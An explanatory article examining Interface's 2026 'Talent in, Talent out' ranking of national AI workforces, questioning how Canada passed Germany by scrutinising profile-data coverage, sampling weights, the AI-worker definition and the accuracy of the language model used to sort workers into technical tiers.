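# Interface's 2026 ranking of AI talent: how Canada passed Germany and how far to trust the result

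## What the study found and who made it

Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) compares how many people work in artificial intelligence (AI) in 84 countries. Interface, a Berlin think tank for technology policy, published it on 29 April 2026. By its count, the United States has the most AI workers, followed by India, the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. Germany has the largest AI workforce in the European Union, but the German news agency dpa reported the result as a loss because Canada had moved ahead.

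In this study, a country's AI talent pool ranges from people with only an interest in AI to researchers who build neural networks. The figures come from profile data, which are the jobs, skills and degrees that people list on professional networking sites. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, collects these data, and its September 2025 dataset covers about 616 million people worldwide.

### The authors, the funder and the earlier papers

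Siddhi Pal, Catherine Schneider and Ruggero Marino Lazzaroni (2026) wrote *Talent in, Talent out*. Schneider is interface's senior policy researcher for the AI workforce, and Lazzaroni is a doctoral researcher and machine-learning consultant. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung, the foundation that owns the optics company Zeiss, funded the study as part of a project on the strengths and weaknesses of AI in Germany and Europe. That focus may explain why the study covers German cities and German gender figures at length but contains almost nothing on Canada.

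Interface has studied AI talent for some years, at first under its former name, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV). *AI Talent Flows in Germany* (Maham, Heumann and colleagues, 2023), from the SNV period, followed the careers of AI doctoral students at German universities. The 2026 study updates two later and broader papers. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (July 2024) examined the migration of AI workers between countries, and *Technical Tiers* (April 2025) introduced a way of sorting those workers by how closely they work with the technology. To measure change over time, the new study compares data from September 2025 with a snapshot from April 2024. The authors call this a year-on-year comparison, though the gap is seventeen months.

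### The ranking by total

The United States and India are far ahead of every other country, with India narrowly second. The Indian city of Bengaluru alone has over 207,000 AI workers in this count, far more than all of Germany. Anna Desmarais's Euronews article *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?* puts the United States and India at "nearly a million" each. That is hard to reconcile with interface's own figure of about 1.6 million AI workers worldwide, which leaves at most about 1.2 million for the two countries together after subtracting the United Kingdom, Canada and Germany. Part of the gap may come from differing definitions, since the study's summary describes the 1.6 million as "technical" professionals and its methodology describes them as the entire AI workforce. The discrepancy makes the exact size of the two national totals uncertain but doesn't affect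 their order.

The United Kingdom ranks third, with roughly 145,000 AI workers according to Desmarais. Germany ranks fifth, with about 117,000. Interface confirmed Germany's total and rank in a September follow-up, *Germany's AI Divide* (2026), which put the country's AI workforce at double that of Italy, the next largest in the EU.

*Talent in, Talent out* names Canada only once in its text, in the methodology's list of 84 countries, which begins with the United States, India, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. The list is not marked as a ranking. Canada's lead over Germany appears only in an interactive chart of the top 25 countries.

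The row appears to rank countries by their total number of AI workers. For several countries the study gives the number of AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, and multiplying that by the population gives a rough total. These totals fall steadily down the row: about 46,000 for the Netherlands (eighth), 42,000 for Singapore (ninth), 31,000 for Israel (twelfth), 29,000 for Switzerland (sixteenth), 23,000 for Ireland (twenty-third), 14,000 for Denmark (thirtieth) and 2,000 for Luxembourg (sixty-fifth). One press figure conflicts with this order, because Desmarais appears to count France among the ten largest, while the row has it fourteenth. But Pal and colleagues write that France's position has dropped significantly, which fits the lower place better.

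Canada ranks fourth, so its total must be between Germany's 117,000 and the United Kingdom's 145,000. Its lead over Germany could be anywhere from a few hundred people to 28,000.

Germany is fifth among the 84 countries counted, but the count leaves out China's domestic workforce because the networking sites behind the data have few users there. Pal and colleagues cite independent estimates of more than 500,000 technology workers in cities such as Beijing and Shanghai. Not all of them work in AI, but it would be surprising if China as a whole had fewer than 117,000 people who do. With China included, Germany would very probably be sixth.

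### What counts as an AI worker

The German total is the sum of three groups, which Interface calls tiers. A language model reads each profile and assigns the person to a tier.

Tier 0 covers people in non-technical jobs in the AI industry and people in other fields who have shown an interest in AI. It would include a marketing manager at an AI company, or an accountant whose profile lists machine learning courses. Pal and colleagues call this group "AI-curious and AI-literate". Germany has nearly 25,000 people in this tier.

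Tier 1 consists of software developers and data specialists. They may use basic machine learning, such as linear regression (fitting a straight line through data to predict a value), but they do not develop advanced AI systems. Germany has more than 75,000 Tier 1 workers.

Tier 2 is probably what most people picture as AI talent. Its members develop, apply or research deep learning, a family of methods for training neural networks with many layers that underlies image recognition and chatbots. Germany has over 17,000 people in this tier.

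These figures add up to the 117,000. Almost two thirds of the German talent pool is tier 1, about a fifth is tier 0, and only about one person in seven works directly with deep learning. Anyone who takes the total as the number of people building AI models overstates that number by a factor of nearly seven.

Germany's rank also changes with the tier. It is fifth in tier 1 but fourth in tiers 0 and 2. (Interface sorted workers into tiers for only the 29 of 84 countries with enough profiles, so these ranks come from a smaller field.) Four countries have more AI workers than Germany in total, but only three have more in tier 2, so at least one of the four must be behind Germany there. It cannot be the United States, which leads the tier, or the United Kingdom, since Pal and colleagues describe Germany as "closing in on" the British number. That leaves India or Canada, and Canada is likelier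 because its talent pool is far smaller. The press coverage did not mention this. The same reasoning applies to tier 0, with a little less certainty. If Canada is behind Germany in both tiers, its lead in the total comes entirely from software developers and data specialists, and Germany still has more people who work on deep learning.

### Total and density

A total measures how much labour a country can draw on, and Pal and colleagues consider it the right measure of whether a country can staff large AI laboratories or big industrial projects. Density is the number of AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, which allows comparison between countries of very different size. Pal and colleagues introduce density as a concentration relative to the labour market, but they calculate it by dividing by the whole population, including children and pensioners.

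The order is different when countries are ranked by density. Singapore leads with 6.94 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, followed by Ireland (4.19), Switzerland (3.25), Luxembourg (3.18) and Israel (3.10). Germany has 117,000 AI workers among some 83 million people, or 1.4 per 1,000.

The table compares the two measures. Interface and Desmarais give the totals for the United Kingdom and Germany, and Italy's total is derived from interface's comparison of Italy with Germany. The densities for the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland and Ireland are also published. The remaining numbers are calculated from these figures and from population.

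| Place by total | Country | AI workers (about) | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | United Kingdom | 145,000 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Canada | 117,000 to 145,000 | 2.8 to 3.5 |
| 5 | Germany | 117,000 | 1.4 |
| 7 | Italy | 58,000 | 1.0 |
| 8 | Netherlands | 46,000 | 2.56 |
| 9 | Singapore | 42,000 | 6.94 |
| 16 | Switzerland | 29,000 | 3.25 |
| 23 | Ireland | 23,000 | 4.19 |

Canada has about half as many inhabitants as Germany, so now that it has passed Germany in total AI talent, it must have at least twice as much per inhabitant. That would have been true even if Canada had stayed just behind in the total. The change in rank that made the news is small compared with this difference.

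In a very small population, a few hundred profiles can decide a country's density ranking. Interface applied a minimum of 1,000 individuals per country, and its 84 countries include Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a Caribbean state of roughly 100,000 people. If that minimum refers to AI workers, the islands would have about 10 per 1,000 inhabitants, well above Singapore. An error in the recorded locations is a more plausible explanation than a real concentration of AI workers.

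Density also varies widely within countries. According to interface's September follow-up, Berlin has about 4.1 AI workers per 1,000 inhabitants, nearly as many as Ireland and almost three times the German average.

### Stock and flow

The ranking compares stocks, the number of AI workers in each country at one date. The title *Talent in, Talent out* refers to flows, the number who move in or out over a period. Much of the study deals with flows, but Germany's fifth place is based on its stock in September 2025.

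Migration is only one reason a country's stock of AI workers changes. Graduates start their first jobs, developers retrain, older workers retire, and some people add AI skills to a profile they have had for years. A country can lose workers to its neighbours every year and still have a growing talent pool if enough new people enter the field at home. Germany seems to be an example. It has the EU's largest stock, but interface notes that its own earlier research found more AI workers leaving Germany for Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States than arriving from those countries.

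A fall in the ranking is even weaker evidence that people are leaving, because it also depends on the country that moved ahead. Germany's tier 2 workforce grew by 65 per cent in 2025, to more than 17,000, according to *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, an article in the research policy news service Science Business. The article cautions that some of the swings in the data may come from the method. If the figures are right, though, Germany fell a place while its most specialised group of AI workers was growing fast.

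### The headline and the study

The dpa notice ran in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Handelsblatt*, t-online and many other outlets. Interface lists it among its press coverage under the English title *dpa: Germany loses AI-ranking place to Canada*. According to Interface's short summary, Germany remains the top AI hub in the EU but has dropped to fifth worldwide, behind Canada. Pal and Schneider see an opportunity for Germany in restrictive American immigration policy and cuts to science funding, which in their view have redirected AI workers to Europe. They also warn that the falling share of women in Germany's AI workforce threatens the country's position in the long run.

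Canada plays no part in the study's own argument. Pal and colleagues present Germany and the Netherlands as Europe's emerging hubs for tier 2 workers, and France as the country that has lost ground. They report that Germany, Finland and Switzerland are training more of their own AI workers. Their main worry about Germany, which dpa placed further down its report, is the low and falling share of women. Women's share of German tier 2 workers fell from 21.4 to 19.3 per cent between the two snapshots. The workforce parity gap, which is women's share of the whole workforce minus their share of the AI workforce, widened from 19.2 to 23.3 percentage points. Pal and colleagues are also wary of talk of an AI race, and ask whether the competition is "for more, or for better".

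Other journalists reported the same data as good news for Germany. Science Business put Germany among the winners in its headline, and Desmarais opened her Euronews article with Ireland, Germany and the Netherlands as countries that increasingly attract AI workers. Neither article mentions Canada. The Euronews article also confuses total with density. It says the Netherlands has the highest number of AI engineers in the EU, but in the study, the Netherlands has the highest density of tier 2 workers, and Germany has the highest number.

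Dpa's version is a fair reading of the ranking, but it implies that Germany fell from fourth to fifth, and the earlier rank is hard to confirm. Pal and colleagues write only that Germany "now ranks fifth". Their text doesn't give Germany's rank in April 2024 or the number of AI workers Canada had then.

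## Finding AI workers in online job profiles

Official statistics don't count AI workers in Canada and Germany in a comparable way, so Interface counted them using online job profiles. These profiles contain far more detail than a government survey, but they only cover people who describe their work in public, which Canadians do much more often than Germans.

### Why official statistics fall short

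Governments count workers mainly through labour force surveys, in which a representative sample of households answers questions about work. Statistical offices then give each job an occupation code, and codes with more digits describe narrower categories. In the international system, ISCO-08, one two-digit group includes software developers, database administrators and network specialists. A university researcher in AI usually falls under teaching professionals. The data available for international comparisons are often no more detailed than this. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how much work in each occupation AI agents could take over, used employment figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO) for 146 countries. The figures were available by two-digit group for 126 countries and only by one-digit group for the other 20.

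Narrower codes would solve only part of the problem, because people with the same job title can do different work. Interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) gives the example of a software engineer who spends 80 per cent of her time on machine learning, while a colleague with the same title writes only conventional software. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also concludes that technical AI roles do not fit existing occupation or skill categories.

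People's descriptions of their own jobs are more informative. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) scored LinkedIn job descriptions by the share of the work that involved writing, testing and debugging code. The share averaged 47 per cent for software engineers and 5 per cent for design engineers, though both count as technical staff.

Job advertisements also describe skills, and they respond quickly to changes in the market. Indeed Hiring Lab (2024), the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that the site's postings follow official vacancy figures well in six countries, including Germany. But advertisements measure demand, so a company that advertises and hires nobody adds to the count, while a researcher who has held the same post for ten years does not. Computing and management jobs also make up a larger share of the American postings used in *Extracting O*NET Features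 from the NLx Corpus* (2025) than of employment. Changes in the sources can make comparisons over time unreliable. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) used postings from more than 45,000 websites, but advised against comparing them with the previous year's because the supplier had added sites.

Payroll and social insurance records come closest to a full count of employees. Germany's Federal Employment Agency has data on every job subject to social insurance contributions, with a delay of about six months. Such records are excellent for totals but generally don't show whether an employee trains neural networks. People who publish research papers are easier to identify as AI specialists, but most developers never publish.

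Online job profiles combine a person's job titles, skills, degrees and location in one record, so Interface can use the same data to count AI workers and to trace where they studied.

### What Revelio Labs collects

Revelio Labs draws on professional profiles, employee reviews, job postings and American layoff notices, according to its *FAQs*. The profiles are the relevant data for counting people, and LinkedIn is the main source the company names.

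The raw profiles include fake accounts and duplicates. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025), which documents the company's American employment figures, describes how the company handles both. A model checks for signs of fraud, such as digits in a name or too few connections for someone supposedly senior. Another program compares names, education and work history, and merges profiles that probably belong to the same person.

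Revelio Labs also uses the rest of a person's profile to predict skills they have not listed. This helps with workers who describe themselves briefly, and Interface treats it as a partial remedy for differences in how people in each country present themselves. However, the model has little information to use when a profile is very short.

The dataset's size has varied. Interface's 2024 data covered 659 million people, and its September 2025 data 616 million. *Remote work expands pathways to upward career mobility* (2026) reports 606 million for the end of 2024. The world's workforce did not shrink by tens of millions in that time, so the changes must come largely from how the company collects, cleans or selects profiles.

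### Who is missing

*AI's Missing Link* (2024), Interface's paper on women in AI, compares the number of Revelio profiles in each country with the World Bank's estimate of its labour force, and the differences are very large.

| Country | Profiles (million) | Labour force (million) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160.7 | 170.6 | 94% |
| Netherlands | 8.8 | 9.9 | 89% |
| Canada | 17.6 | 21.6 | 81% |
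| United Kingdom | 27.7 | 34.7 | 80% |
| France | 20.4 | 31.8 | 64% |
| Germany | 11.1 | 44.4 | 25% |
| India | 68.0 | 593.7 | 11% |
| China | 30.2 | 779.9 | 4% |
| Japan | 2.4 | 69.3 | 3% |

Canada has half as many workers as Germany but 6.5 million more profiles. Language is probably one reason, since coverage is also high in Australia and Ireland. It can't be the only one, because the Netherlands and Denmark have similar coverage.

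Most of the workers missing from Revelio Labs' data seem to have no LinkedIn account. Interface suggests a different reason, that Germans may be more concerned about privacy, as Revelio Labs uses only publicly accessible data. The *Labor market indicator*, a project by Germany's Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) and LinkedIn, puts the network's active membership in Germany, Austria and Switzerland at more than 19 million. Revelio Labs had 15.8 million profiles for the same three countries, though the dates do not match exactly. Their combined labour force is about 54 million, so even if every LinkedIn member had a public profile, coverage would be only around 35 per cent.

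Some AI workers in Germany may use Xing, a German professional network that competes with LinkedIn. If Revelio Labs does not collect Xing profiles, anyone who is only on Xing is absent from its data.

The percentages in the table also need some caution. Revelio Labs excludes students, interns, freelancers and people at companies with fewer than five profiles from its own American statistics. That leaves about 104 million people, or 65 per cent of the workforce, compared with 94 per cent in Interface's table. Canada's 81 per cent is probably too high for the same reason.

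These figures also don't measure the coverage of AI workers, who are more likely than most people to have a profile. Interface relies on this in India, where it assumes that the data include most AI talent despite covering only 11 per cent of the labour force. Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo (2026) lend the idea some support in *A Practical Guide to LinkedIn Advertising Reach Data for Social Science*, where they argue that whether someone is on LinkedIn can depend more on profession than on country. Teachers mostly serve a local public and have little need for an online presence, while consultants and finance professionals benefit from one everywhere. AI workers are more like consultants, so the gap in coverage between German and Canadian AI workers is likely to be smaller than the gap between 25 and 81 per cent, but Interface gives no separate figure for them.

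### China and other countries with few profiles

Interface left China out of the ranking because of low coverage. The same argument applies to Japan, whose coverage in the 2024 table is even lower, yet Japan is one of the 84 countries included. South Korea, at 8 per cent, is also included. Interface's country list appears to be ordered by total, and if so, Japan comes twenty-eighth, behind Ireland and Bangladesh. Japan's labour force is about 25 times the size of Ireland's, so it is hard to believe that Japan has fewer AI workers, and low coverage is a much better explanation for its position.

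Other organisations have used a fixed threshold. The LinkedIn hiring data in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* covered countries where at least 40 per cent of the labour force was on the network. The report also included China and India, which fell below the threshold, because of their economic importance, with a warning to treat their figures with care. By Revelio's numbers, Germany would also have fallen below the threshold.

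### What weighting can repair

Revelio Labs uses sampling weights to try to correct for people who have no online profile. A worker's weight is 1 divided by the probability that the worker has a profile. In Revelio Labs' *Methodologies*, an American engineer with a 90 per cent chance of having a profile counts as 1.1 people, and a German nurse with a 25 per cent chance counts as 4.

To estimate these probabilities, the company compares the number of profiles in each occupation with official employment figures. It has detailed occupational figures for the United States, and extends the results to other countries with ILO data. In doing so, it assumes that occupation and country have independent effects:

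probability for German engineers = probability for engineers × probability for Germany

For example, if the coverage rate for engineers were 90 per cent and the country rates were those in the table above, a German engineer would have a 22.5 per cent chance of appearing in the data and a weight of 4.4. A Canadian engineer would have a 73 per cent chance and a weight of 1.4.

If Germany has 10,000 AI engineers, the number who actually have a public profile determines whether the weight of 4.4 produces the right total.

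| AI engineers with a profile | Profiles found | Count after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,500 | 6,700 |
| 22.5% | 2,250 | 10,000 |
| 45% | 4,500 | 20,000 |

Weighting works if AI engineers have profiles at the rate the formula assumes. If they are twice as likely to have one, the weighted count is twice the true number. An overcount could well happen in Germany, where AI workers may use LinkedIn nearly as much as AI workers abroad, while the rest of the workforce uses it less than workers in other countries do.

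Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo describe a similar error. Dividing the number of tax lawyers on LinkedIn by all LinkedIn users makes South Korea appear to have an unusually high proportion of them, because few other Koreans use the site. They recommend checking the data against a group whose real size is known, such as the employees of a large accounting firm. Interface could check its data against German AI companies or research institutes that publish their staff numbers.

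The correction is more thorough for the United States, where Revelio Labs also adjusts for metropolitan area, industry and the headcounts that listed companies report. The general method used for Germany and Canada depends much more on the assumption of independence.

### How Interface selects the AI workers

The 2026 study does not list the criteria for entering the AI talent pool. Interface set them out in its 2024 paper, which counted 1,587,621 people. The 2026 total is also about 1.6 million, so the criteria have probably not changed much.

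Interface includes a person in the pool on the basis of a job title or a skill. The title of any past position counts if it includes "machine learning", "artificial intelligence", "computer vision" or "AI". Interface also searches English translations of foreign job titles, but only for the full terms, because abbreviations can mean something else in other languages. That could be a disadvantage for Germany, where the usual abbreviation for AI is KI. Someone whose title is "KI-Entwickler" (AI developer) would have to qualify through a skill.

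Any one of 11 skills is enough:

- machine learning, deep learning, neural networks and genetic algorithms
- artificial intelligence and natural language processing
- computer vision and machine vision
- the software tools TensorFlow, scikit-learn and CUDA

Interface rejected Python and C++ as too general. It also dropped "machine translation", because human translators often list it, and "NLP", because personal coaches use it to mean neuro-linguistic programming rather than natural language processing. PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow, is not among the 11, though most people who use it probably also list machine learning.

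In the 2024 pool, 63 per cent of people qualified through skills alone, 26 per cent through job titles alone and 10 per cent through both. About half of the skill matches came from skills that Revelio Labs had predicted. These shares imply that at least a quarter of the whole pool, and perhaps a third, had neither an AI job title nor an AI skill on their profile and were counted because a model inferred that they know about AI.

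Other definitions are stricter. *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (Hemmen and Pal, 2024) uses LinkedIn's own, which requires two AI skills or a current AI job. CSET counts only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. Interface's broad rule usefully includes students and specialists with vague titles such as "principal engineer", but it also includes people who once took a course.

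To test the rule, Interface looked up 100 randomly chosen people from the pool and could not confirm that 16 of them were AI talent. Some had deleted or changed their profiles, so the true error rate may be below 16 per cent. With a sample of 100, the share of correct matches could plausibly be from about 76 to 90 per cent. If the sample reflected the pool, it included only a handful of people in Germany, too few to tell whether the rule works as well there as in Canada. Interface did not measure how many AI workers the rule misses, which is much harder to do.

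It is also unclear which of Interface's figures are weighted. The 1.6 million appears to be an unweighted count of profiles, because the 2024 subgroups are whole numbers that add up exactly, while weighted counts from Revelio Labs are decimals. But the national totals add up to about 3 million. The Euronews figures give nearly a million each for the United States and India, and the published densities and the order of the country list imply at least 1.1 million elsewhere. Interface most likely found 1.6 million profiles and then used weights to estimate the national totals.

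If so, low coverage does not necessarily mean Interface has undercounted Germany. With a weight of 4.4, the German total of 117,000 would come from only about 26,000 profiles, and any mistake in the weight or the selection would grow more than fourfold. Canada's total would depend much less on weighting. Since Canada's lead is at most 28,000, a moderate error in the German weight could decide which country comes fourth.

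### Tests against official records

Several comparisons have found that profile data tracks trends in official statistics fairly well. Revelio Labs compared monthly changes in employment in its American data with those in the government's monthly survey of employers. It reports the correlation as 0.74 in one place and 0.80 in another, where 1 would mean the two series move in perfect step. The correlation with the government's household survey was about 0.3, but the correlation between the two official surveys is no higher.

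For Germany, Destatis compared the rate at which LinkedIn members start new jobs with social insurance records. Monthly changes in the two had a correlation of 0.84. The match was closest in information and communication, the sector that includes software companies, which is encouraging for a study of AI workers. But hiring rose much more steeply over the years in the LinkedIn data than in the official data, possibly because LinkedIn members change jobs more often than other Germans. Destatis also cautions that the indicator measures new hires and cannot show how the total number of workers has changed, which a ranking by total requires.

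Other tests examined who is in the data. *Monitoring Gender Gaps via LinkedIn Advertising Estimates* (2023) found that LinkedIn reliably reflects the gender gap in Italian employment but over-represents people aged 25 to 34. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) compared American graduates in Revelio's data with a government survey and found too many business and communications graduates and too few engineering graduates. This suggests that technical workers aren't always the easiest to find online.

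Tests of absolute numbers are less reassuring. Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo found 1.5 million chief executives on LinkedIn in the United States, while official statistics for 2018 recorded 195,530. Many of the rest presumably run very small businesses or use the title because it sounds impressive. People may list AI skills for that second reason too. In the United Arab Emirates, the number of LinkedIn members adding AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025, according to Interface. The Center for Global Development's *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*, which also uses Revelio data, notes that the rapid growth of the AI-skilled workforce complicates comparisons between years. Some of that growth comes from people learning new skills, but some may come from people describing their old work in new terms.

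## Sorting the workers by technical depth

The AI talent pool contains research scientists as well as people who once took an online course. Interface uses a language model to sort them into three tiers, but the model got one profile in five wrong in Interface's own test. These errors matter most for tier 2, the smallest group and the one policymakers care about most.

### What separates the tiers

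Research on AI jobs has usually sorted jobs into two groups, AI and non-AI. *Solving Europe's AI talent equation* (Pal, Schneider and Nurski, 2025), a joint paper by Interface and the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes how researchers do this with job advertisements. Some count every advertisement that mentions at least one AI skill, while others require two to exclude accidental matches. With either method, a country where many workers use AI tools can look the same as one where many build them.

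Counting each skill separately would show the difference, but advanced skills depend on basic ones. For example, hardly anyone designs a neural network without first learning to program. The tiers therefore group skills that usually occur together. The table lists some examples from *Technical Tiers*.

| | Tier 0 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Business, arts or humanities degree; online course | Degree in computer science, statistics or data science | Master's or doctorate in machine learning |
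| Tools | No-code platforms, consumer AI applications | SQL, Tableau, scikit-learn | TensorFlow, PyTorch, software for training on many chips at once |
| Jobs | Project manager, business analyst, UX designer | Software developer, data analyst, database administrator | Machine learning engineer, computer vision engineer |
| Projects | Managing the introduction of an AI product | Customer segmentation, forecasting | Large language models, image recognition |

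Tier 2 requires a current job that directly involves deep learning. A former machine learning engineer who now runs a sales department would not qualify, although her old job title keeps her in the talent pool. Interface puts everyone in the pool who does not fit the other two tiers in Tier 0.

### How the model assigns a tier

The model is Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024 and anyone can download. Interface chose it partly for transparency and to avoid depending on another company's service. Interface also reports that Llama did better than proprietary models in preliminary tests, but gives no scores.

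The model processes one profile at a time. Its prompt instructs it to write out its reasons, referring to the person's skills, education and job titles, before giving a label of 0, 1 or 2. This technique, called chain-of-thought prompting, tends to make language models classify more accurately. Researchers can also use the written reasons to look for patterns in the model's mistakes.

Interface tuned the prompt with DSPy, a tool from Stanford University. The user specifies a task and a way of scoring the answers, and the software tries different instructions and examples to find a prompt that scores well. To test the final prompt, Interface's researchers classified 100 profiles by hand and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched for 80 of the profiles.

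This test is fair only if Interface did not use the 100 profiles to tune the prompt. Otherwise the prompt may work better on those profiles than on the rest. Interface calls them a test set, which suggests that it kept them separate, but it mentions no other labelled profiles that DSPy could have used for tuning.

The 2026 study uses the same model, and Interface again reports 80 per cent on 100 profiles. This figure probably comes from the original test rather than a new one on the September 2025 data. Much better models were available by then, but changing the model would have made it harder to compare the two years.

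### A borderline profile

Suppose a woman in Cologne works as a data scientist for an insurance company. She has a master's degree in statistics, and her profile lists Python, SQL, scikit-learn and TensorFlow. She describes her current job only as "predictive models for claims".

Her degree, job title and most of her skills point to tier 1. TensorFlow points to tier 2, since people mainly use it to build neural networks. But nothing in the profile shows that she uses deep learning in her current job, so tier 1 is the better label. If she added that her models estimate damage from photographs, she would belong in tier 2, even though her work was the same.

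The model could easily misclassify her. It might give TensorFlow too much weight, and TensorFlow might be a skill Revelio Labs predicted rather than one she listed.

Large language models (LLMs) make the tiers harder to separate. Interface lists them among typical tier 2 projects, while Pal and colleagues list prompt engineering, or writing good instructions for such models, under tier 0. Someone who "works with LLMs" could be a marketing specialist who drafts text with a chatbot or a researcher who trains one. A web developer who connects a commercial chatbot to a company's website is somewhere in between, and the definition of tier 2 includes people who apply generative models as well as those who develop them.

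### How good is 80 per cent?

With only 100 test profiles, the accuracy figure is itself uncertain. The usual formula for the margin of error on a share, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / number of profiles)

For a share of 0.8 and 100 profiles, this gives 0.078, or about 8 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72 to 88 per cent.

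Interface considers 80 per cent sufficient and compares it with studies in which language models sorted texts by policy topic with 58 to 83 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was about 92 per cent in studies that combined several answers into a consensus. The comparison is of limited use because sorting texts into many topics is harder than sorting workers into three tiers.

A better comparison is with labelling every profile "tier 1", which requires no model. According to Pal and colleagues, 63 per cent of AI talent in the average European country is in tier 1. If the test profiles had a similar mix, this rule would have been right 63 per cent of the time. Llama's 80 per cent is clearly better, but it still makes slightly more than half as many errors as the rule.

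The hand labels are also open to dispute. Interface admits that human experts also find such profiles hard to classify, and it does not report whether two people labelling the same profile would have agreed. In some of the 20 disagreements, the model's answer may have been as defensible as the researcher's.

The most important missing figure is the accuracy for each tier. An overall accuracy of 80 per cent could come from a model that confuses project managers with developers, which doesn't affect the tier 2 count, or from one that labels ordinary developers as deep-learning specialists, which can make that count far too high.

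### A sample or everyone?

In 2025 the model classified only a sample of the talent pool. Interface drew 1,000 profiles at random from each of 31 countries. The countries were India and those members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that had more than 1,000 people in the pool. The resulting 31,000 profiles were about 2 per cent of the pool. The paper's summary refers to "a sample of 1.6 million individuals", but that is the size of the whole pool.

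According to the appendix to the paper by Pal and colleagues, Interface turned these samples into national figures by multiplying each tier's share of the 1,000 profiles by the country's total AI workforce. If Germany's 2026 figures were calculated the same way, the model put about 145 of 1,000 German profiles in tier 2, since 14.5 per cent of 117,000 gives the published 17,000. Each profile in the sample would then represent 117 people.

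It is unclear whether Interface did the same in 2026, because the study does not give the number of profiles the model classified. Some evidence suggests that it classified only a sample. Interface refers readers to the 2025 paper for the full method, and it reports tiers only for 29 countries "where sample robustness permits classification". All 84 countries in the study had at least 1,000 individuals. If the model had classified everyone, Interface would apparently have had as many labelled profiles for each country as it used per country in 2025, and no obvious reason to report tiers for only 29.

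The figures for cities suggest that Interface used far more than 1,000 American profiles. It gives Seattle 2.81 tier 2 workers per 1,000 inhabitants, or roughly 11,000 workers in a metropolitan area of about four million people. Interface counts nearly a million AI workers in the United States, so if it had sampled only 1,000 of them, each profile would represent almost 1,000 workers. The Seattle figure would then rest on about a dozen people, too few to justify two decimal places.

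The same doubt applies to Germany's cities. Interface counts over 3,000 tier 2 workers in Munich and 2,850 in Berlin, so it ranks Munich first in the EU. In a national sample of 1,000, these numbers would correspond to about 26 and 24 profiles. The margin of error on the Munich figure would be about 1,100 people, so the order of the two cities would be a matter of chance.

Interface's September follow-up does not resolve the question. It divides the German workforce by state, industry and country of training, not by tier. Interface describes the paper as an analysis of "approximately 117,000 talent profiles", but "profiles" may mean people here. Taken literally, the phrase would make the German total an unweighted count, which is unlikely given the worldwide figures.

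Interface either classified far more profiles in 2026 than in 2025 or published city figures that its sample could not support. A sample of 1,000 is therefore best treated as the worst case. The table shows what that sample size would mean for Germany.

| German tier | Workers (about) | Share of pool | Margin in points | Margin in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,000 | 21% | 2.5 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 75,000 | 64% | 3.0 | 3,500 |
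| 2 | 17,000 | 14.5% | 2.2 | 2,500 |

The margin of 2,500 people is about 15 per cent of tier 2, while the margin of 3,500 is only about 5 per cent of tier 1. If the model classified 10,000 German profiles, the tier 2 margin would shrink to about 800 people. If it classified every profile, there would be no sampling error.

The sample size is known for 2025, so we can estimate which differences between countries might be due to sampling. *Advanced AI expert migration*, Siddhi Pal's May 2025 article for the global affairs magazine Diplomatic Courier, gives the tier 2 shares as 27 per cent in South Korea, 20 per cent in Poland, 18 per cent in Germany and 10 per cent in the United States. For two samples of 1,000, the difference between shares of this size has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points. South Korea's 9-point lead over Germany is too large to be a sampling accident, but Poland's 2-point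 lead could be one. Germany ranks fifth by tier 2 share in the PDF of Interface's paper and sixth in the web version.

Sampling error also does not account for who has a profile. South Korea and Japan have two of the three highest tier 2 shares and very low coverage, while the United States has one of the lowest shares and very high coverage. Perhaps the few Koreans and Japanese on an international networking site are unusually specialised, while almost everyone in America has a profile. India does not fit this explanation, since its coverage is low and its tier 2 share was the lowest of the 31 countries.

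The tier 2 share of Germany's AI workforce has fallen from 18 per cent to 14.5, slightly more than chance would be likely to produce between two samples of 1,000. Yet the number of tier 2 workers reportedly rose by 65 per cent over roughly the same period. That growth implies about 10,300 such workers at the start, and if they made up 18 per cent of the workforce, the total was only about 57,000 people. For both figures to be right, Germany's AI workforce would have had to double in seventeen months. A change in the data or the weights is a much more likely explanation.

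### How mislabelling inflates a small group

A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct wrong labels. If the model makes the same kind of mistake throughout, the results will be biased even with a million profiles.

Consider a country where 10 per cent of AI workers truly belong in tier 2. Suppose the model recognises 80 per cent of them and wrongly puts 10 per cent of everyone else in the same tier. For 1,000 profiles, the result looks like this:

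| | Labelled tier 2 | Labelled tier 0 or 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly tier 2 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly tier 0 or 1 | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The measured share of tier 2 workers is 17 per cent instead of 10, and more than half of the people labelled tier 2 do not belong there. Yet the model is right about whether someone is in tier 2 in 89 per cent of cases. If it also confused tiers 0 and 1 in another 9 per cent, its overall accuracy would be 80 per cent, the figure Interface reports.

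As a formula:

measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of real tier 2 workers whom the model correctly classifies as tier 2, and the false alarm rate is the share of other people whom it wrongly classifies as tier 2. The false alarm rate matters more because it applies to a group nine times as large.

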